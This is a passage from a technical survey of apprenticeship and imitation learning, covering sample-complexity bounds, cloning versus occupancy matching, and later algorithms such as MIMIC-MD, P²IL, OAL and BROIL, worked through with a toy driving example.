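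Comparing types of features shows more directly why linear classes fail, because only φ changed while the learning algorithm stayed the same. Features from a random, untrained network did well on the four-legged robot but poorly on the Cheetah and Walker tasks. Features trained to distinguish the apprentice from the expert did well overall, but they needed some of the same stabilising techniques as adversarial methods and still fell short of the forward dynamics model. A linear reward class can therefore support good imitation on complex robots if its features suit the task.

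Nothing guarantees that the learned features can express the true reward. Jain and colleagues expect features that distinguish many kinds of behaviour to be rich enough, and their scores support this for these ten tasks. However, all the demonstrations came from a trained agent, so the experiment does not address the problems that Orsini and colleagues found with human demonstrations. Jain and colleagues also acknowledge that SFM does not remove the difficulty of discovering good behaviour by trial and error.

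Learned features also make it harder to improve on a bad expert. A designer can say that speed and safety are good, but usually can't say whether a larger value of a number inside a neural network is good or bad. So SFM allows weights of either sign, as Abbeel and Ng did. SFM would learn to stay in the ditch if it were given the dawdling expert and features that distinguish Lane from Ditch.

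## How many demonstrations the methods need

The experiments with GAIL and SFM used between 1 and 240 recordings of the expert. The number an apprentice needs depends mainly on how accurately it must estimate μ_E. Abbeel and Ng derived the first bound on this number in 2004, using a standard result about averages.

### The bound on expert trajectories

By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of m independent random numbers between 0 and 1 differs from its expected value by more than τ with probability at most 2e^(−2τ²m).

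In one recording, a feature's discounted total lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so multiplying it by 1 − γ puts it between 0 and 1. With k features, the probability that at least one estimate is too far off is at most the sum of the separate probabilities. This step, the union bound, gives

P(some rescaled total is off by more than τ) ≤ 2k e^(−2τ²m).

Abbeel and Ng want μ̂_E to lie within ε/2 of μ_E, which leaves the other half of the tolerance for the projection algorithm's own error. A vector with k entries is at most √k times as long as its largest entry, so it is enough for every entry to be accurate to within ε/(2√k). Setting τ = ε(1 − γ)/(2√k) and allowing a failure probability of δ gives

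m ≥ 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² · ln(2k/δ).

Syed and Schapire's 2007 bound for MWAL is

m ≥ 2/(ε′(1 − γ))² · ln(2k/δ),

where ε′ is at most ε/3. The factor k has gone because the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. The error in w · μ̂_E is then a weighted average of the errors in the separate features, so it cannot exceed the largest of them, and each feature needs an accuracy of ε′ whatever k is.

For 100 features, a discount factor of 0.9, a tolerance of 1 and a failure probability of 0.05, the 2004 bound is about 166,000 trajectories and the 2007 bound is about 14,900. With ε′ = ε/3 and k features, the 2007 bound is 9/k times the 2004 bound, so it is lower only when there are more than nine features.

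Syed and Schapire do not credit MWAL with this gain, because after corresponding with Abbeel they believed that the same analysis applies to the projection algorithm. The argument is easy to check when some mixed policy can achieve the estimate μ̂_E. The absolute values of the weights in Abbeel and Ng's class also sum to at most 1, so estimating each feature expectation to within ε/2 is enough. That requires 2/(ε(1 − γ))² · ln(2k/δ) trajectories, or about 1,660 in the example.

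### Why far fewer often suffice

On Abbeel and Ng's gridworlds, a few trajectories brought the apprentice close to the expert, but the bound for 64 features and an accuracy of 0.01 on the rescaled totals is about ten million trajectories.

One reason for the difference is that Hoeffding's inequality holds for every possible distribution, including one in which half the recordings score the minimum and half the maximum, while real recordings usually vary less. In the driving example, the dawdling expert's totals could lie anywhere from 0 to 2, but their standard deviation is only 0.36. About 50 recordings therefore give an estimate within 0.1 of the true mean of 4/3 with 95 per cent probability, whereas Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound require about 880. The bound also treats a two-minute drive as one observation, however many cars the driver meets.

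A small sample can still lead to a poor policy. *Bootstrapping Apprenticeship Learning* (2010) reports that when demonstrations cover only a small part of a large state space, the quality of the learned policies is highly sensitive to errors in the estimated feature totals.

### The cost of a richer reward class

In Syed's thesis, part of the goal of apprenticeship learning is to use few demonstrations. The number of demonstrated trajectories may grow only polynomially with the number of features, 1/ε and the largest possible value of a policy. The number of states may affect the computing time but not the number of demonstrations. A short list of features makes this possible, but more demonstrations cannot make up for a missing feature.

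Giving every state-action pair its own feature omits nothing the reward could depend on, but on the 128 by 128 grid it raises k from 64 to 65,536, and the 2004 bound grows about 1,900 times. The 2007 bound less than doubles, but this is misleading because the weights must still sum to 1. To meet that constraint, the designer would have to divide a reward of 1 for every pair by 65,536, and the tolerance would shrink by the same factor.

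A fairer test lets the reward for each pair take any value from 0 to 1. The errors in all the estimated occupancies can then add up. If a pair accounts for a fraction p of the expert's visits, its estimated occupancy is typically off by at most √(p/m)/(1 − γ). A deterministic expert takes only one action in each state, so with S states there are at most S such errors, and their sum is largest when the visits are spread evenly:

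total error ≤ √(S/m)/(1 − γ).

An apprentice that matches the estimated occupancies as closely as possible has an expected loss no larger than this. The number of recordings it needs now grows in proportion to the number of states.

### Imitation as classification

In 2010 Syed and Schapire, in *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*, calculated how much value behavioural cloning can lose. They considered episodes of H steps without discounting, in which each state has an unknown reward between 0 and R_max. The apprentice trains one classifier per time step to predict the expert's action. If each classifier errs with probability at most η on the states that the expert visits at that step, then

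V(apprentice) ≥ V(expert) − 2√η H² R_max.

The factor H² appears because one mistake may reduce the reward for the rest of the episode. If the apprentice departs from the expert with probability at most c at each step, it departs at some point in the episode with probability at most cH. A departure loses at most HR_max in reward, so the expected loss is at most cH²R_max.

The square root arises because the expert may choose actions at random. Syed and Schapire pick a threshold c and separate the states in which the expert takes the apprentice's action with probability at least 1 − c from the rest. In the first group, the small differences between expert and apprentice add at most cH²R_max to the loss. In every other state, the classifier errs with probability above c, so these states make up at most a fraction η/c of the expert's visits at any step. They add at most (η/c)H²R_max. The sum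 is smallest at c = √η. For a deterministic expert, the first term is zero and the loss is at most ηH²R_max.

Their second guarantee suits experts who are close to optimal:

V(apprentice) ≥ V(expert) − 4ηH³R_max − Δ,

where Δ is the amount by which the expert falls short of the best possible value. Suppose H = 100, R_max = 1 and the classifiers make one error in a million. The first guarantee allows a loss of 20, and the second allows 4 plus Δ. Reducing the loss by half requires a quarter of the error rate in the first bound, but only half of it in the second, apart from Δ.

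A good expert is easier to imitate because any actions it chooses between at random must be about equally good. Under the weights (1/5, 4/5), the half-fast expert is optimal, and a classifier that always predicts "fast" in Lane is wrong half the time. The resulting driver still earns 8/5, the same as the expert. The bound is too loose to cover a classifier that errs this often. Even for an optimal expert, it improves on the trivial limit of HR_max only if η is below 1/(4H²), which for 100 steps means fewer than one error in 40,000.

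### Cloning from recordings alone

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) replaces the classifier's error rate with the number of recordings, N. It assumes a finite number of states, S, and rewards between 0 and 1. A policy may depend on the time step as well as the state.

When the expert is deterministic, a clone makes mistakes only in states that no recording visits at the same time step. If the expert is in a given state with probability p at that step, the state adds p(1 − p)^N to the expected error, which is less than 1/N for every p. The error rate is therefore at most S/N, and the expected loss is at most of order

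SH²/N.

For an expert who acts at random, Rajaraman and colleagues obtain the same bound with an extra factor of log N. Their apprentice copies the observed frequencies of the expert's actions. It does not need accurate estimates of those frequencies, which would take much more data, because the errors cancel on average as long as the apprentice stays in states it has seen.

They also prove that no method that has only recordings can improve on SH²/N in general. The worst case does not improve even if the apprentice can practise for N episodes and ask the expert what to do in each state it reaches. In a state that never came up, the apprentice knows neither the expert's action nor where any action leads.

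### When matching beats cloning

If the apprentice knows the transition probabilities, the earlier calculation for occupancy matching carries over with H in place of 1/(1 − γ), so the loss is at most of order H√(S/N). This bound is smaller than cloning's when there are fewer than SH² recordings. Ignoring constant factors, with 20 states, 100 steps and 2,000 recordings, the matching bound is 10 and the cloning bound is 100, the maximum possible loss. Both bounds reach 1 at 200,000 recordings. Beyond that, cloning has the lower bound because its bound falls as 1/N rather than 1/√N.

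In some problems, matching does much better than its general bound. In *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (2022), Xu, Li and colleagues studied a class of MDPs in which mistakes are permanent. The expert's action earns 1 in any good state and can lead to every other good state. Any other action earns nothing and sends the apprentice to a bad state, where it stays without reward. Robots that fall over and games that end when the player dies have roughly this structure. Their method, TV-AIL, minimises the total variation distance between the apprentice's occupancies and the recorded ones at each step. With known transitions and a deterministic expert, its loss is at most of order min{1, √(S/N)}, however long the episode.

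Xu and colleagues illustrate the reason with a two-step episode and two good states, which are equally likely at the start. The two recordings both start in the first state, then one stays there and the other moves to the second. A clone has no recorded action for an episode that starts in the second state, so it picks one of two actions at random. It errs in a quarter of all episodes and loses 1/2 on average. The matching apprentice has no recorded action there either, but it can predict that the wrong action leads to the bad state, which neither recording visits at the second step. Matching the second step therefore requires the right action at the first. Only the last step of an episode has no later step to constrain the choice of action, which is why the loss can still be as high as about 1.

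They tested both methods on a 20-state MDP of this kind and on Hopper. The table gives the average loss relative to the expert.

| Task | Steps | Recordings | Cloning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20-state MDP | 1,000 | 1 | 998.9 | 0.7 |
| 20-state MDP | 1,000 | 10 | 997.6 | 0.6 |
| Hopper | 100 | 1 | 2.6 | 15.9 |
| Hopper | 1,000 | 1 | 2,543 | 33 |
| Hopper | 1,000 | 10 | 1,397 | 7 |
| Hopper | 2,000 | 1 | 6,241 | −32 |

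Matching was far better than cloning in long episodes. In the shortest Hopper episodes, cloning lost less on average, but the difference was about as large as the spread between runs.

### When cloning beats matching

The advantage disappears if the later steps contain no information about the earlier ones. Xu and colleagues show that matching can lose as much as its general bound, H√(S/N), when the agent can never leave its starting state. Cloning does well in this case because one recording from a given starting state shows what the expert does there at every step. A clone therefore fails only when it starts in a state missing from the recordings. Its expected loss is at most SH/N, which is lower than the matching bound when there are more recordings than states.

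Matching does worse because it fits accidents of sampling. Suppose there are two such states, each the start of half of all episodes, but only four of ten recordings begin in the second. The apprentice cannot change how often it starts there. If it always takes the recorded action there, that action occurs in 50 per cent of episodes instead of the recorded 40 per cent. If it takes a different action on one visit in five, the recorded action occurs in 40 per cent of episodes, matching the recordings, but the other action occurs in 10 per cent instead of none. The total mismatch is the same, so the solver may return either policy, even though all four recordings show the same action in that state.

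Rajaraman and colleagues' algorithm MIMIC-MD removes this fault by combining the two methods. It copies the expert in every state that appears in the first half of the recordings. It then uses the second half to estimate how often the expert's trajectories pass through states missing from the first half, and matches the occupancies of those trajectories only. Those trajectories are at most about SH/N of the total, so the sampling error is much smaller. The table compares the guarantees for a deterministic expert, ignoring constant factors.

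| What the apprentice has | Method | Bound on loss |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | Cloning | SH²/N |
| Recordings and transition probabilities | Occupancy matching | H√(S/N) |
| Recordings and transition probabilities | MIMIC-MD | the smaller of H√(S/N) and SH^(3/2)/N |
| Recordings and transition probabilities, with permanent mistakes | TV-AIL | the smaller of 1 and √(S/N) |

Even when the transitions are known, the worst-case loss depends on episode length. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) proves that with three or more states, the worst-case loss of any method is at least of order H^(3/2)/N. An optimal expert again makes the task easier. For three states and rewards only at the final step, the paper gives an algorithm whose loss is of order 1/N if the expert is optimal for the true reward.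 Without that assumption, no algorithm can guarantee even √H/N with high probability.

### Large policy classes and small reward classes

These bounds are useless when there are infinitely many states. Later work instead uses bounds that depend on the size of the set of candidate policies or rewards. According to *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025), Foster, Block and Misra showed in 2024 that cloning a deterministic expert to within ε takes on the order of log|Π|/ε demonstrations, where |Π| is the number of candidate policies. The 2025 paper's method, which learns a model of the environment and trains against an adversary, needs on the order of log 𝒩/ε² demonstrations, where 𝒩 measures the size of the reward class.

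Which method needs less data therefore depends on whether the policy or the reward is simpler to describe. When the policy has hundreds of inputs but the reward depends on only a few features, matching may need fewer demonstrations despite its 1/ε² factor. If the apprentice must come very close to the expert, the other method's 1/ε factor matters more.

Randomness also affects the two methods differently. Behavioural cloning can recover the dawdling expert's entire policy from any one recording that reaches the ditch, but estimating that expert's feature expectations to within 0.1 takes about 50 recordings, because the car enters the ditch at a random time. When nothing in the environment is random, the 2025 bound for the adversarial method also improves to order 1/ε, apart from an optimisation error.

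### Learning the transitions from the recordings

The bounds for matching assume that the apprentice knows the transition probabilities or can estimate them by practising. Syed and Schapire's 2007 paper sketches a version of MWAL for an apprentice that has only recordings of the expert.

1. Estimate each transition probability from its frequency in the recordings.
2. Keep these estimates for the state-action pairs that the expert visited often. With A actions, the threshold is of order S²/(4ε²) · ln(S³A/ε) visits.
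3. Build a model in which every other pair leads to an artificial dead state.
4. Run MWAL in this model.

The dead state, which Syed and Schapire adapted from Kearns and Singh's E³ algorithm for reinforcement learning, makes the model pessimistic. The expert rarely takes an action outside the familiar pairs, so the expert's value in the model is close to its true value. If the dead state is no better than any real state, the model cannot greatly overestimate the value of any policy the apprentice might choose. An apprentice that does well in the model should therefore do about as well or better in the real environment.

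The sketch adds only an error of order ε to MWAL's guarantee if the number of trajectories is at least of order

S³A/(8ε³) · ln(S³A/(δε)) + SA · ln(2SA/δ).

This bound on the number of trajectories is polynomial but very large. On the 128 by 128 grid with ε = 1, its first term is more than two trillion even before the logarithm is included. Doubling the number of states multiplies the bound by at least eight, whereas cloning's bound only doubles.

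The apprentice may also no longer outperform a bad expert. Recordings of the dawdling driver never show the car recovering, so in the model that action leads to the dead state. If both features are zero there, recovering appears no better than staying in the ditch, and the game value in the model is 0 instead of 4/15. If the driver recovered even occasionally, enough recordings would show where that action leads, and MWAL could then find fast-and-recover.

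## Later algorithms built on the game and the linear program

LPAL works only in small environments with known dynamics, accounts for only the worst permitted reward, and leaves ties unresolved. GAIL works in large environments with unknown dynamics but lacks the global guarantee. Later researchers returned to the game and the linear program to fix particular weaknesses, keeping a guarantee where they could.

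### A smaller program

Kamoutsi, Banjac and Lygeros (2021), in *Stochastic convex optimization for provably efficient apprenticeship learning*, let each reward weight take any value from −1 to 1. The adversary then sets each weight to 1 or −1, depending on whether the expert or the apprentice has more of that feature. The largest shortfall is therefore the sum of the absolute differences in feature expectations, and the apprentice's problem is to

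minimise Σᵢ |Σ φᵢ(s, a) x(s, a) − μ̂_E(i)| subject to the Bellman flow constraints.

This is a convex program, but x still has one entry per state-action pair. Kamoutsi and colleagues therefore search only among combinations x = θ₁b₁ + … + θ_d b_d of a few fixed vectors, such as the occupancy measures of d known policies that try every action. This leaves d unknowns. Because a combination may have negative entries or break the flow equations, Kamoutsi and colleagues add both violations to the objective, multiplied by a penalty λ. The algorithm then runs as follows.

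1. Start with θ = 0.
2. Pick one state-action pair and one state at random. Use the pair to estimate the slope of the penalty for negative entries, and the state to estimate the slope of the penalty for broken flow equations. Dividing each by the probability of that pick makes the estimates correct on average.
3. Take a small step downhill, and if θ leaves a ball of fixed radius, move it to the nearest point in the ball.
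4. After T steps, average the values of θ and compute a policy from the positive entries of x, as LPAL does.

The final x may violate the constraints slightly, so it may not be the policy's true occupancy measure. The total difference between the two is at most (2N + E)/(1 − γ), where N is the total magnitude of the negative entries in x and E is the total error in the flow equations. For example, the three recordings of the dawdling expert gave occupancies of 7/6 for driving fast and 5/6 for staying in the ditch. Each flow equation is off by 1/8, so the bound is 1/2. The resulting policy is fast-and-stay. Its true occupancies are 4/3 and 2/3, which differ from the estimates by 1/3 in total.

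The theorem bounds the apprentice's mismatch relative to every θ in the ball. With high probability, the mismatch is at most the sum of the mismatch of the policy for θ, an error of order ε, and the constraint violation of θ multiplied by at least 1/ε. The apprentice therefore does nearly as well as the best policy that the chosen vectors can represent exactly, but the guarantee is weak if none of those policies is good. With suitable sampling probabilities, the number of steps depends on d and not on the number of states, though it grows roughly as 1/ε⁴. The designer must still know the dynamics, because step 2 requires the probability of reaching the sampled state from every state-action pair.

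### Sampling in place of transition probabilities

In another paper from 2021, Kamoutsi and her co-authors replaced these probabilities with a simulator that returns a random next state for any state-action pair. According to Junca and Leiva, the method starts from the dual program and removes its constraints by Lagrangian duality. In the notation used for LPAL's dual, one player chooses w and V to minimise, and the other chooses x ≥ 0 to maximise,

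Σₛ α(s)V(s) − w · μ̂_E + Σ x(s, a)[w · φ(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a)V(s′) − V(s)].

The bracket is positive when w and V violate the dual constraint for that pair, so the x player puts more weight on that pair. One simulated transition gives an unbiased estimate of the bracket, so both players can use stochastic mirror descent, a kind of gradient descent that uses sampled gradients and penalises distance from the current point. The multiplicative weights method is mirror descent with KL divergence as the distance.

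A simulator can start from any pair on request, but a real car can't. Viano, Kamoutsi and colleagues (2022), in *Proximal Point Imitation Learning*, need only the transitions that the apprentice experiences while following its own policy. Their theory assumes a linear MDP, in which a state-action pair affects the next state only through its features:

P(s′ | s, a) = Σᵢ φᵢ(s, a) ωᵢ(s′).

Each ωᵢ is a probability distribution over next states, and the m features of each state-action pair are non-negative and sum to 1. The same features must also express the reward. In the driving example, two features are enough to predict the next state, one for returning to Lane and one for landing in Ditch, but any reward built from them would be the same for driving slow and recovering. Expressing speed and safety as well takes four features, one for each pair, so the assumption doesn't reduce the size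 of the problem in this example.

The algorithm, P²IL, uses the proximal point method. In each round it solves the game with an added penalty for moving away from the previous policy. The apprentice's part of the solution has a formula, which leaves one function to minimise over the reward weights w and a vector θ that defines the action values Q(s, a) = θ · φ(s, a):

(1/η) log Σᵢ νᵢ e^(ηδᵢ) + (1 − γ)[Σₛ α(s)V(s) − w · μ̂_E].

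Here π is the previous policy, and νᵢ is its expectation of feature i, multiplied by 1 − γ. The function V(s) = (1/κ) log Σₐ π(a | s)e^(κQ(s, a)) is a smoothed maximum of the action values. The number δᵢ = wᵢ + γ Σ ωᵢ(s′)V(s′) − θᵢ measures how far θ is from satisfying the Bellman equation for feature i. The first part of the objective is a smooth penalty that replaces the dual constraints, and the second is LPAL's dual objective. The constants η and κ set the size of each update. Each round has three steps.

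1. Run the current policy and record transitions.
2. Use them to estimate gradients, and adjust w and θ together until the function is close to its minimum.
3. Multiply each action probability by e^(κQ(s, a)) and rescale so that they sum to 1.

After K rounds, the algorithm returns a mixture of the policies from all the rounds. Step 2 adjusts the reward and the action values together by optimizing a single convex function, so they cannot cycle as they could if updated alternately, which is how GAIL updates its classifier and policy.

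If step 2 were exact, the apprentice's largest shortfall, multiplied by 1 − γ, would be at most

(1/K)(log m/η + log A/κ) + ε,

where A is the number of actions and ε comes from estimating the expert. The first term falls as 1/K, while MWAL's error falls as 1/√T. In practice, step 2 is inexact, and the full guarantee requires on the order of 1/ε² expert trajectories and 1/ε⁵ transitions. Making the result ten times more accurate therefore multiplies the transitions by 100,000. The bound also does not include the game value v*, so it promises no improvement over a bad expert.

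The guarantee requires every policy the algorithm produces to explore all directions of the feature space. Viano and colleagues call this condition mild and note that it is common in reinforcement learning theory. But the condition can fail as policies become more deterministic. For example, a driver who always goes slow experiences only one feature vector.

P²IL outperformed GAIL and IQ-Learn in small environments, where the researchers could implement it without practical shortcuts. With neural networks, it performed well on pole balancing and acrobot, though not as well as IQ-Learn, and it matched the expert on four simulated robots, including Ant.

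In another test, P²IL learned from an expert in one gridworld, and the researchers then changed what each action did. The imitated policy failed in the changed gridworld, but a policy trained on the learned reward was optimal. The researchers do not expect learned rewards to transfer in general, since many rewards can explain the same behaviour and not all of them work after such a change.

### Learning without a solver or a model

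Syed and Schapire's method for unknown dynamics sends every unfamiliar action to a dead state, which discourages the apprentice from trying it. Shani, Zahavy and Mannor (2021), in *Online Apprenticeship Learning*, do the opposite and add a bonus to the reward for unfamiliar actions, so that the apprentice tries them and learns where they lead. They also count what the apprentice loses while it is learning. For K practice episodes, their objective is the regret

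max over R in the class of Σₖ [V_R(π_E) − V_R(πₖ)],

where πₖ is the policy in episode k. In the theory, episodes last H steps and the class contains every reward between 0 and 1, which may differ at each step. Each episode of their algorithm, OAL, has five steps.

1. Follow the current policy and update the estimated transition probabilities.
2. Use these estimates to calculate how often the policy takes each action in each state.
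3. Calculate the policy's action values under the current reward plus the bonuses.
4. Multiply each action probability by an exponential of its action value and rescale.
5. Raise the reward where the expert goes more often than the apprentice and lower it where the expert goes less often, keeping it between 0 and 1.

Steps 4 and 5 are both mirror descent updates, so both players move gradually and the apprentice never has to solve a complete MDP. In MWAL, only the adversary moves gradually. Each player has low regret against whatever the other does. The apprentice's total regret is at most the sum of the two players' regrets plus an error from estimating the expert.

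With S states, A actions and N expert recordings, the average loss per episode is at most of order

√(H⁴S²A/K) + √(H³SA/N),

apart from logarithmic factors. More practice reduces only the first term. With 20 states, two actions and ten steps, the first term reaches 1 after eight million practice episodes and the second after 40,000 recordings, ignoring constants. No episode can lose more than 10. Unlike the theory of P²IL, this result does not assume that the policies explore well by themselves. However, its reward class has no designer-chosen features, so the apprentice would learn to imitate the dawdling expert.

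Shani and colleagues tested the bonuses in a small MDP and averaged the results over 400 runs. The bonuses consistently lowered regret, even when the apprentice began with a transition model estimated from the recordings. If recordings are plentiful, though, cloning is enough and the apprentice has less reason to explore.

They also built a version with neural-network policies and compared it with GAIL on simulated robots, using ten expert trajectories. They tested one variant with a neural-network reward and another with a linear reward. Both outperformed GAIL in the learning curves, and the linear variant did almost as well as the neural one. In the introduction, however, they claim only that OAL is comparable to GAIL. An off-policy learner, which reuses old experience, substantially improved all three methods.

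Like SFM's scores, the linear result suggests that a linear reward class alone does not explain why linear methods failed on Ant and Humanoid in 2016, though the features may have differed. Shani and colleagues point out that the optimal policy for a linear reward can be good even if that reward differs from the true one.

### What the adversary compares

In *Of Moments and Matching*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) study how the adversary's information affects the growth of errors over an episode. They distinguish three games by the moments the adversary compares. A moment is the expected value of a function, and feature expectations are one example.

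In the game used so far, the adversary compares total rewards along whole trajectories, so the apprentice has to act in the environment. The adversary can instead compare the values of the apprentice's and expert's actions using only the states in the expert's recordings, as in behavioural cloning. It can also compare action values in the states that the apprentice visits, as in DAgger (2011), but this requires an expert who can be asked what to do in any of those states.

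The table gives the order of the largest possible loss in an episode of H steps, assuming that rewards lie between −1 and 1 and that the apprentice solves its game with an average error of ε per step.

| What the adversary compares | What the apprentice needs | Bound on loss |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards along trajectories | recordings and practice | εH |
| Action values in the expert's states | recordings only | εH² |
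| Action values in the apprentice's states | practice and an expert to ask | εCH |

The number C measures recoverability. It is an upper bound on how much value the expert could lose by taking a single wrong action and then returning to its own policy. C is small if the expert can quickly recover from any mistake, but it can be as large as H if a mistake is permanent, in which case asking the expert no longer removes the quadratic growth.

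Swamy and colleagues illustrate the difference with a cliff. The expert stays at the top, and one wrong action sends the apprentice to the bottom for the rest of the episode. A clone that errs with probability 0.001 at each of 100 steps spends nearly five steps at the bottom on average. An adversary that compares actions only at the expert's states detects just the small error rate at the top, while one that compares trajectories detects the time spent at the bottom, so a policy with this fault cannot accurately solve the trajectory game.

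These bounds hold for any algorithm that solves the corresponding game, and the first two have matching lower bounds. They do not determine how many recordings the apprentice needs, because ε includes the error in estimating the expert. The reward classes also contain −R whenever they contain R, so the apprentice is not guaranteed to outperform a bad expert.

*A unifying, game-theoretic framework for imitation learning* (Swamy, 2021) describes a general method for solving all three games, in which one player changes slowly with a no-regret algorithm while the other plays its best response. MWAL is an earlier example of this method. In the new algorithm AdRIL, the adversary is a growing store of past behaviour. It gives expert actions a reward of 1 and the apprentice's actions from round k a reward of −1/k, and the apprentice responds by reinforcement learning. AdVIL applies the general method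 using only recordings.

The third algorithm, DAeQuIL, replaces DAgger's fixed measure of error with one that an adversary chooses in each round. Swamy reports a test with a simulated drone in a forest, where the expert sometimes swerved left around a tree and sometimes right. DAgger learned the average of the two and flew straight into the first tree, while DAeQuIL learned to swerve and got through.

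### Balancing the average and the worst case

LPAL gives full weight to the worst reward in its class, however implausible. In *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, Brown, Niekum and Petrik instead use a probability distribution over rewards. The distribution can be a prior from earlier tasks, or a posterior that Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning computes from the demonstrations. That method assumes that the expert is more likely to choose better actions than worse ones.

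Their method, BROIL, draws N reward functions from the distribution and calculates the apprentice's margin Mᵢ over the expert under each. It then maximises a weighted average of the mean margin and the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the mean of the worst margins. If the designer sets the tail at the worst 5 per cent, CVaR is the average margin over that 5 per cent. With equally likely samples and a tail fraction τ, the linear program is

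maximise λ(1/N) Σᵢ Mᵢ + (1 − λ)[σ − (1/(τN)) Σᵢ zᵢ] over x, σ and z, subject to

- zᵢ ≥ σ − Mᵢ and zᵢ ≥ 0 for every sampled reward i
- the Bellman flow constraints on x.

Each Mᵢ is a linear function of x. The variable σ corresponds to B in LPAL, except that some margins may fall below σ, with a penalty of zᵢ. When λ = 0 and the tail contains only one sample, the program maximises the smallest sampled margin, as LPAL maximises the smallest margin over features. When λ = 1, it maximises the average margin. For any λ above zero, the average also breaks ties between policies with equal tails.

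In the driving example, suppose the ten sampled weights on speed are 0.05, 0.15, and so on up to 0.95, and the tail is the worst tenth. Against the half-fast expert, fast-and-recover has an average margin of 4/15 and a worst margin of −2/15. Copying the expert has a margin of zero under every sample. BROIL therefore chooses fast-and-recover if λ is above 1/3 and copies the expert if it is below, whereas LPAL always copies this expert.

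Brown and his co-authors first tested BROIL without demonstrations, on the problem of when to replace ageing machine parts. Doing nothing had a low average cost but a small risk of very high costs. The policy never replaced parts when λ was 1, but when λ was 0 it always replaced them in the oldest of four states and sometimes in the second and third. Values of λ in between produced policies with slightly lower expected value but much better results in the worst cases.

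In a gridworld with one demonstration, the expert avoided red cells, but the demonstration did not show how bad they were. The version of LPAL tested tried to match the expert's feature totals exactly, which produced a highly random policy that did not always finish quickly. BROIL did better than LPAL both on average and in the tail. However, the test scored both methods under the posterior that BROIL had optimised against, so it does not show what happens when the posterior is wrong.

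BROIL solved problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop, but computing the posterior usually requires solving many MDPs first. The linear program also needs a finite environment with known dynamics. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends BROIL to continuous environments with unknown dynamics by deriving a policy-gradient update for the same objective. Unlike the linear program, this method can get stuck in local optima.

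### Starting from a guess at the reward

Junca and Leiva use one guessed reward function R̂ instead of a distribution. The guess must come from information other than the demonstrations, such as market prices. Their program chooses R to minimise

c‖R − R̂‖₂² + (1 − γ)[max over π of V_R(π) − V_R(π_E)],

where every entry of R lies between −1 and 1 and c measures the designer's trust in the guess. Without the first term, this is LPAL's dual with a much larger reward class. No features are necessary.

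Solving for R first shows what the program asks of the apprentice. As long as the limits on R do not interfere, the apprentice maximises

(1 − γ)[V_R̂(π) − V_R̂(π_E)] − (1 − γ)²‖x − x_E‖₂²/(4c).

The apprentice tries to outperform the expert under the guessed reward but is penalized for visiting different state-action pairs from the expert. If c = 0, it copies the expert exactly. Suppose the expert is the dawdling driver and the designer guesses that speed and safety matter equally. The apprentice then has the same occupancies as a mixture that follows fast-and-recover with probability 30c/19 and fast-and-stay otherwise. This probability is 0.16 at c = 0.1, and once c reaches 19/30 the apprentice always leaves the ditch. The guess thus lets the apprentice improve on the expert, as the known signs of the features did in the original game.

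The algorithm is again stochastic mirror descent on a game without constraints. In each iteration, it samples transitions from the simulator and state-action pairs from the expert, moves R and V down their estimated slopes, and updates the apprentice's occupancies multiplicatively. It returns the averages over all iterations. To solve the game to within ε on average, it needs a number of iterations of order

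max{c²S³A²/ε², SA log(SA)/ε²}.

This method improves on how LPAL chooses a reward, but the guess adds the S³ term, so the method does not solve the problem of large state spaces.

The main test used a model of a shop that stocks up to 15 units of a product. In truth, each unit cost 3 to order and 0.5 to hold, and sold for 15. The expert acted as if ordering cost 5 and holding cost 8, so it kept too little stock. Junca and Leiva guessed an ordering cost of 4, a holding cost of 2 and a price of 14. With c = 0.1, the apprentice's policy matched the optimal one except at the five highest stock levels.

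Much of this success probably came from the guess, which was closer than the expert's beliefs to the true values of both costs. The learned reward corresponded to an ordering cost of 3.4, a holding cost of 2.3 and a price of 14.1. The demonstrations had moved the holding cost further from its true value of 0.5, toward the expert's mistaken value. Junca and Leiva leave open how to choose c, which is difficult because the designer usually doesn't know whether the expert or the guess is more accurate.
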